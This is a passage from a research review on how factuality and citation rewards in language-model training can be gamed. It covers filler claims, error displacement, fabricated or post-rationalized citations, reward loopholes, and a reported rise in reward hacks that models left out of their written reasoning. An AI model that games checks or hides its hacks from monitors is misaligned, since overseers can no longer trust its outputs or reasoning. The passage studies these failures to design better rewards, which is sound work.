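The claim counts suggest that FactGRPO training added little or no filler. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the base model lost 1.4 of its 12.0 supported claims per biography, and FactGRPO lost 1.1 of 10.1. On the other long-answer prompts, the base model lost 4.0 of 19.9 and FactGRPO lost 4.4 of 17.6. The proportion of filler may have risen slightly on those prompts, from 20% to 25%, but it did not rise in the biographies. A run without the relevance judge also produced about as much filler as the run with it.

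Omission is the clearer shift, but the comparison on the common model doesn't show that the reward caused it. Each method except FactAlign first trained the model to imitate selected answers, then used the reward or preference data. After the imitation stage, FAITH's biographies had already shrunk to three words, FLAME declined 86% of short questions, and FactGRPO declined 42%. The later stage barely changed these figures.

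FactGRPO, by contrast, declined far fewer short questions than the base model. Its wrong answers rose from 154 to 534 out of 1,000, and its right answers from 34 to 52. This resembles error displacement, because training checked only long answers and the extra errors appeared in short ones. However, nearly all of the change came from the imitation stage, which also taught the model a new answer format. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of choosing example answers by their VeriScore results.

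The test of the reward itself was weak. Training lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward rose by only 0.014, so the test cannot show how a model would achieve a larger increase. The researchers also trained only one model with each method, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

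One released model, which FactAlign's developers trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did better. The researchers compared it with the original on 190 prompts using SAFE, which ignores irrelevant claims. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Neither omission nor filler explains this modest improvement. When the researchers trained a smaller model this way themselves, it got slightly worse, but they had left out part of the training data.

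### What VeriScore gets wrong

If VeriScore often makes mistakes, a higher score may not mean fewer errors. Two of the researchers therefore judged 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They relied on the search results that VeriScore would use and counted a claim as unsupported if those results did not settle it.

Among the claims on which the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The judgements were also difficult for the two people, who agreed on 78% of the claims (κ = 0.50).

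Wrong rejections reduce a model's reward for making true claims, so it could learn to favour facts that are prominent on the web over obscure ones that are equally true. Nobody has tested whether this happens, but specialised scientific claims seem especially vulnerable to it.

The filler counts are probably much too high, both before and after training. They rely on a language model's labelling of each claim as relevant or irrelevant, and the people in the audit confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

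### Larger gains in the original study

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained the same Llama model for longer and adjusted all its weights. They report averages over six sets of prompts and compare several versions of the reward. The last column reports GPT-4o's choices between each trained model's answers and the base model's.

| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Preferred to the base model |
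|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| First term only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| First term and detail (a = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| First term and judge | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (a = 0.01) | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three (a = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The main version, which used the first term and the judge, cut unsupported claims by about half and increased supported ones, which it could not have done just by leaving claims out.

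Without the judge, the share of supported claims was slightly higher, but GPT-4o rated the answers lower. Adding the detail term widened the gap. The team found more general statements in these answers that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model identified Leon Wildes as an immigration lawyer and then listed facts about immigration law.

This is better evidence than the reproduction that training can add filler, although the team didn't count the filler claims. The added statements were true and unsupported claims fell sharply, so this isn't error displacement.

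The judge seems to have prevented most of this, even though its verdict was worth only 0.1, possibly because the answers were long. An answer with 29 supported claims out of 40 scores 0.71 on the first term, and ten filler claims would raise that to 0.76. That gain of less than 0.06 is smaller than the 0.1 from winning the judge's preference. In the shorter invented answer, ten filler claims added 0.13.

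The main weakness is that VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores. The team ran it with a different language model for each purpose, so the trained model is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one version. But no person checked the results, and because VeriScore wrongly rejects some claims, a model could improve its score by choosing facts that are easier to verify.

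Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models on VeriScore for comparison with their own method. They used a score out of 100 that combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims. The results varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0, but three Qwen3 models changed little, with Qwen3-8B going from 65.6 to 65.2 and the largest, Qwen3-14B, from 67.5 to 69.2. The reproduction also used Llama-3.1-8B as its base model, so its lack of clear gains may be due more to the short training than to the model's size.

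### Rewarding only answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a different reward, which gave an answer 1 point if an LLM judge found no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Adding true but unnecessary claims to an answer with two detected errors therefore leaves its score at 0.

The team compared this all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore by training Qwen3-8B on each. Before training, 76.2% of the claims in the model's biographies were unsupported. The share fell to 51.7% with VeriScore and 45.8% with the all-or-nothing reward. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answer quality, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. The model trained with VeriScore tended to write superficial, general descriptions.

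The all-or-nothing reward led to shorter answers, mostly because the model left out claims that weren't correct. Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions from the PopQA dataset, the trained model declined to answer 55%. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%, as calculated from the reported rates.

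This reward also has a gap, because an invented claim passes if the documents don't mention it. A model could have learned to replace contradicted claims with claims that nobody can check. The final evaluation would probably have revealed this, because it counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5 per biography by this stricter standard, which is good evidence that the model didn't make that substitution.

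Other versions of the training did go wrong. When the team weakened its usual penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers. With a reward based on the percentage of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. So a second group also saw filler when the reward depended on a percentage.

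The size of the benefit remains uncertain. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the all-or-nothing reward, its score rose only from 65.6 to 65.8. Their score also counts supported claims, but the number of supported claims hardly changed in the original experiment, so the different measure doesn't explain the conflicting results. Llama-3.1-8B did improve, from 61.5 to 68.1.

### Checks with a deliberate gap

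For ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the true error rate with another imperfect check. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this by choosing a task in which they could calculate the right answer. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model has to explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features those were.

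The true score penalises both missing and unnecessary features. The researchers trained a small model on this score and on several flawed versions of it. The table shows the true score on new sets of rules after training, with two values where they ran the experiment twice. Before training, the true score was 0.731.

| Reward | Gap in the check | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
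| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors | Misreads 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors | Misreads 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Slightly misreads the explanations | 0.865 |

The sufficiency check tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. In the first run, the model learned to name more features, and it scored 0.940 on this check while its true score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run lists eight features when only three determined the decision. The extra features resemble filler claims because they make the explanation worse without lowering its score on the check.

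The check with outdated rules gave many wrong scores, but this did no harm because it usually still ranked the better of two explanations higher, and this kind of training depends mainly on such rankings. Before any training, the researchers found that the sufficiency check ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the two outdated versions they reported. A developer could test a fact check in the same way, using pairs of answers that people have already ranked.

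The sufficiency check did much less harm when the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and models. Training on it still gave a lower true score than exact training in all ten new runs, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. The results are therefore fairly reliable evidence of the effect's direction, but not of its size. No model in the study had more than about four billion parameters, and the task of naming features is much simpler than writing a factual answer.

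In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) asked which of a check's mistakes a model learns to exploit. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a check that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer for each problem. All versions of the check made the same number of mistakes, but they differed in how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

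Before training, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its answers that passed the check were wrong. When each wrong answer that could pass did so on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5% and raised true accuracy to 97%. When one wrong answer passed on every problem, the share averaged 16% after training, ranging from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and accuracy reached only 84%. With GRPO, the family of training methods that includes FactGRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points.

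This happens because the same weights produce the answers to all the problems. If the checks on 63 problems reject a wrong answer, training on those problems also makes the model less likely to give it on the 64th. Training has no such effect when the checks on every problem accept the answer. The pattern disappeared when the team gave each problem its own copy of the model.

Filler made of true general statements passes a fact check in almost any answer, so it resembles the wrong answer that works everywhere. A false claim that passes because one web page is wrong is more like the wrong answer that works only once. If the result carries over to large language models, training would encourage filler and suppress some false claims that the check misses. This is speculative, because the model tested had only about 100,000 parameters and each answer was a two-digit number.

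The number of mistakes a check makes is a poor guide to which ones to fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors the check had accepted. Removing the shared error left true accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher when the model learned in larger steps.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes something similar to displacement in a small training run. Training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention there rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

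A developer can't find such problems by studying the reward more closely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this by comparing a case where every answer the check accepts is correct with one where some are wrong. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so the training records are identical and no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on those records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

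Independent audits of some accepted answers can distinguish the correct ones from errors that passed the check. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to train the model away from accepted errors and towards correct answers. In their test with a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and this correction reversed the trend. Such audits would have to check relevance as well as truth, because filler claims can pass if they are true.

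## Rewards and requests for citations

Automated fact checks do not examine an answer's own citations, so training on their scores shows little about the effects of rewarding or requesting citations. A grader who likes to see sources but never looks them up may prefer an answer with an invented reference to one with no reference. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether models fabricate references for this reason, and registered the predictions and analysis before any model answered a question.

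### Before and after post-training

Naboulsi's 900 questions are split equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concern well-known works, a third concern real but rarely cited works, and a third concern works that do not exist. Twelve open-weight models answered from memory. They come from three families, two based on Llama 3.1 and one on OLMo 2, with one model from each of four training stages. The first stage is the base model, which has only learned to continue text. In the three later stages, known as post-training, the model becomes an assistant by imitating example answers, then learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and then going through a final stage that differs between families.

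An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. On questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of such answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for fully trained ones. This increase overstates the change in how reliable each citation is, because base models seldom cite anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

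Most of the rise had already happened by the end of the imitation stage, which uses no reward. A reward for citations could have caused that part of the rise only indirectly, for instance if the people who chose the example answers favoured ones with sources.

### What a request for sources does

Naboulsi also kept each model fixed and changed only the prompt. The table shows the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation across all the questions.

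| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question and a request for at least two citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations raised the rate by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. The base models mostly stopped citing when asked to, so the fall does not show that they are more careful. When Naboulsi added three more models, the request raised the rate from 48% to 72% in a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, but the changes in the two groups still differed by 41.5 points.

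A request for citations might also make a model write more and so give it more room to fabricate. Naboulsi therefore used a third prompt that did not mention sources but asked for a thorough answer of similar length. Post-trained models fabricated in about 45% of those answers, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations. The demand for a longer answer cannot explain this 28.4-point gap.

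Answers can be counted as fabricated more often partly because they contain more citations. If each citation independently had a 45% chance of being fabricated, 45% of answers with one citation would count as fabricated, compared with 70% of answers with two. In the larger set of models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28. That suggests the request for citations does more than increase their number, but the adjustment is rough because the request also changes that number.

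A fourth prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With this prompt, 32% of answers included any citation, compared with 68% for the plain question.

### Reward hacking or obedience

Naboulsi predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about rarely cited works, because a real answer exists but the model probably can't recall it, so it should be most likely to invent one. Instead, with each stage of training, the odds of fabrication rose by about the same factor for rarely cited works as for well-known ones (ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). The original twelve models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction (0.93, 0.86 to 1.01).

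The failure is stronger evidence against this version of reward hacking than against reward hacking in general. A grader who counts citations without checking them would favour invented citations on any question, not just on tempting questions.

To see which answers such a grader might favour, Naboulsi trained a simple program on surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, using answers from the Llama-based models. The program selected the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from OLMo 2. When both answers had the same number of citations, it barely favoured either one. So a reward for the number of citations would favour the models that fabricate more, but the experiment does not show that any developer used such a reward.

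Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation for invented citations. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions better, and a model that obeys a request for sources but can't look any up will invent some. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require training models on different rewards.

The exact rates are uncertain because of how the study identified fabrications. A program looked up each citation, and an LLM judge with web search checked those it could not confirm. Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations by hand. The combined procedure caught 78% of the fabrications in that sample, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were. No second person labelled any citations. The judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated partway through the study, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected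 the comparison between training stages.

In the hand check, the human label agreed for only 12 of 20 citations that the program had confirmed as real. Naboulsi then had the judge examine 6,852 more citations that the program had confirmed, and the results above include its corrections. Without them, the 47.8 points fall to 33.5 and the 28.4 points to 12.6. The program alone understated the effect because it passed more bad citations when the prompt asked for sources.

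The judge never labelled a citation as a real work that fails to support its claim, so the study cannot show whether post-training or the request also produced more citations of that kind. The study also tested no closed models and no models with search, so its rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

### Citations that follow a few planted words

A model that answers from retrieved passages has less need to invent a reference, but it can write a sentence first and then attach a passage that looks suitable. Researchers call this post-rationalization. The cited passage may support the sentence, so a support check can accept the citation even though the model didn't use the passage to write the sentence.

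Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured post-rationalization with a test that other researchers had devised. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation. A program then copies four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the sentence did not cite, and the model answers again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, it counts as post-rationalized.

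In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control to check that the planted words cause the move. Removing the words restores the original text exactly, and the model always picks its most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer. The control rate is therefore zero, which they confirmed. The control matters more in another version of the test, which plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of those answers cited the altered passage somewhere, but all of them had cited it before the change, so these percentages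 don't show that the planted words had an effect.

The researchers used the test to compare the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it. The training rewarded all three agents for correct final answers, and also rewarded R-Search for steps of its search. The table shows how often the citation followed the planted words on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
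|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training produced no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan's explanation is that no part of the reward depended on which passage the agent cited, so training gave the agent no incentive to cite differently.

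The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, which is half the original rate on NQ, so it may have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers also turned off the agents' own searches to give every model the same passages, although the agents had learned to work by searching repeatedly. Search-R1 declined to answer more often than the original model on every set of questions, so its rates cover a different selection of questions.

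The percentages show how often a deliberately planted phrase can move a citation. Few real passages contain such a phrase, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary citations. The altered passage also contains some of the words in the claim, so a model told to rely on the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not examine the flagged cases by hand to see how often the citation was reasonable.

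### Correcting dead links

A developer can also give the model a checker and let it correct its own references, without changing the training. Rao and colleagues did this with a short program that requests each linked web page. If the server replies that the page does not exist, the program searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page ever existed. Three models answered 435 questions written by experts and could check and replace their links several times before finishing.

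| Model | Dead links before | Dead links after | Links the program could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The program could not classify links to sites that block automated visitors or require payment. Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 such links from an earlier run, and 11% were dead. If that share also holds here, another one or two links in every hundred are dead. In the paper's breakdown of all the links the models proposed, the figure for GPT-5.1 is higher, at 2.4% dead. Even so, the correction clearly worked for these three models. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

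Rao and colleagues checked only whether cited pages exist, not whether the replacement links support the claims. After a warning, a model could reduce the number of dead links by finding a page that contains the fact, removing the citation, or attaching any working page on the same topic. The third would be error displacement. Other models with almost no dead links still cited many pages that did not contain the stated facts, so the low final rates of dead links do not show which of the three happened.

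GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in an earlier run without the checker and 11.1 with it. The model may have dropped doubtful links, but the two figures may not be comparable because the earlier count came from the list of sources its search tool reported.

### Real passages that the agent never retrieved

A stricter check compares each citation with the log of what the agent retrieved. It catches references that the model recalled or guessed, even if the works are real. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a reward that includes this check can still favour an answer that fails it.

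Researchers started from recorded answers by search agents and changed one thing at a time. The reward fell when they deleted the searches or replaced a citation with a nonexistent one. They then replaced a citation with a real passage from the same collection that the agent had never retrieved, leaving the answer and the searches unchanged. On 593 questions, the reward stayed the same or rose in 4.3% of cases when a program picked the replacement by its wording, and in 6.7% when the researchers used the highest-scoring of eight replacements.

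The swap could succeed because the penalty for unretrieved citations was small. The reward subtracted 0.55 times the average of seven warning flags, and only one flag concerned these citations, so triggering it lowered the reward by about 0.08 points. In the most successful case, the swap raised the total reward by 0.81.

The fix was to subtract another 1.2 points for citing an unretrieved passage. No swap then succeeded on any of the 593 questions, so the true success rate for swaps of this kind is below about 0.5%. When the penalty was halved, 3.2% of the swaps still succeeded.

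Adding more penalties made the reward easier to exploit again. A version with several extra checks also subtracted 0.8 points if the cited passage was not one that the test's answer key listed as evidence. In the case above, the original citation was not on that list, so it lost 0.8 points. The replacement avoided this penalty, and the swap changed the reward as follows:

0.81 − 1.2 + 0.8 = +0.41

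Under this version, 3.4% of the swaps succeeded. A check that wrongly penalises an acceptable citation can therefore cancel the effect of a check that works.

Liu and colleagues then trained one agent on the original reward and another on the repaired one. The second agent's share of unsupporting citations was 1.7 percentage points lower (95% interval 0.1 to 3.4), and its share of citations that matched the answer key was 2.0 points higher. But the extra penalty can have had little direct influence, because only 18 of 58,368 training attempts triggered it. It also has no effect when every attempt at a question triggers it, because this kind of training compares attempts at the same question. Each reward had only one training run, so the improvement could easily be ordinary variation between runs.

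The agents also rarely exploited the loophole on their own. In 3,840 new answers each, the agent trained on the original reward never cited a passage it had not retrieved, and the agent trained on the repaired reward did so seven times. The audit is good evidence that the original reward would favour some invalid citations, but no evidence that training led an agent to produce them. An agent can also satisfy the repaired check by citing any passage it retrieved, even one that does not support the answer.

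### Rewards for support

Some developers therefore base part of the reward on whether the cited sources support the claims. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final answer misses shortcuts and hallucinations, so its reward also depends on whether the agent finds and cites the facts leading to the answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) combines an LLM judge's verdicts on support and relevance with the share of citations that match a retrieved source. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is 60% content and 40% format, so an answer with perfectly formatted citations that support nothing would still earn 0.4 out of 1.

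*DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its judge to give full marks if the source supports "most information" in a statement, so a statement with one slightly wrong number could earn full marks. The instructions also describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the source, which favours copying.

Judges can also be too strict. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found that judges rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of citations that supported the claim. According to the paper, training on such verdicts could teach a model to hedge or cite less.

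In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers for the share of their sentences that a small checking model classified as supported by the retrieved passages. The reward did not depend on citation markers. They then used other judges to examine the results.

Copying is an easy way to raise this score. In a set of answers that people had labelled, the passages failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote in their own words, but only 1.9% of the copied ones. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, the expected reward is

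R = 0.878 + ρ(0.981 − 0.878)

An answer entirely in the model's own words would average 87.8%, and one made entirely of copied sentences would average 98.1%. The model could therefore raise its average by copying more, without getting better at describing its sources.

The table shows the results when the team trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward alone, with the usual limit on drift from its original behaviour, and with a penalty for copying. "Empty" sentences are those the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the expected short answers appeared in the text.

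| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Questions declined | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With limit on drift | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward rose every time, while the answers became less informative. The limit on drift prevented extra copying, but the model declined more questions and wrote more empty sentences, which resemble filler claims. With the copying penalty, it declined almost two thirds of the questions.

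These are mostly losses of content rather than error displacement. The team also tested four models on five sets of questions, using Gemma 4, a judge that played no part in training, to assess only the sentences in the models' own words. The ordinary support rewards typically reduced the share of unsupported sentences, the error they targeted, by about a third. Part of the reduction may come from leaving out difficult statements or adding empty ones.

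The team's own method gives credit to a sentence only if less than half of it is copied in runs of five or more words, it adds information beyond the question, and the passages support it. The method scores each sentence separately, so good sentences nearby don't raise the score of a copied one.

This version reduced the share of unsupported sentences by 38% in the typical case and increased the number of supported sentences in the models' own words by 46%. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, where the unsupported share fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Two LLM judges rated the complete answers about as useful as those from the untrained models, and the expected answers appeared about as often as before.

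There is therefore fairly good evidence that support rewards can work without making answers less informative, at least for models of up to nine billion parameters. But the reward would still favour a sentence that paraphrases an error from the passages. The method also gives no credit for declining to answer. Trained models declined less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.
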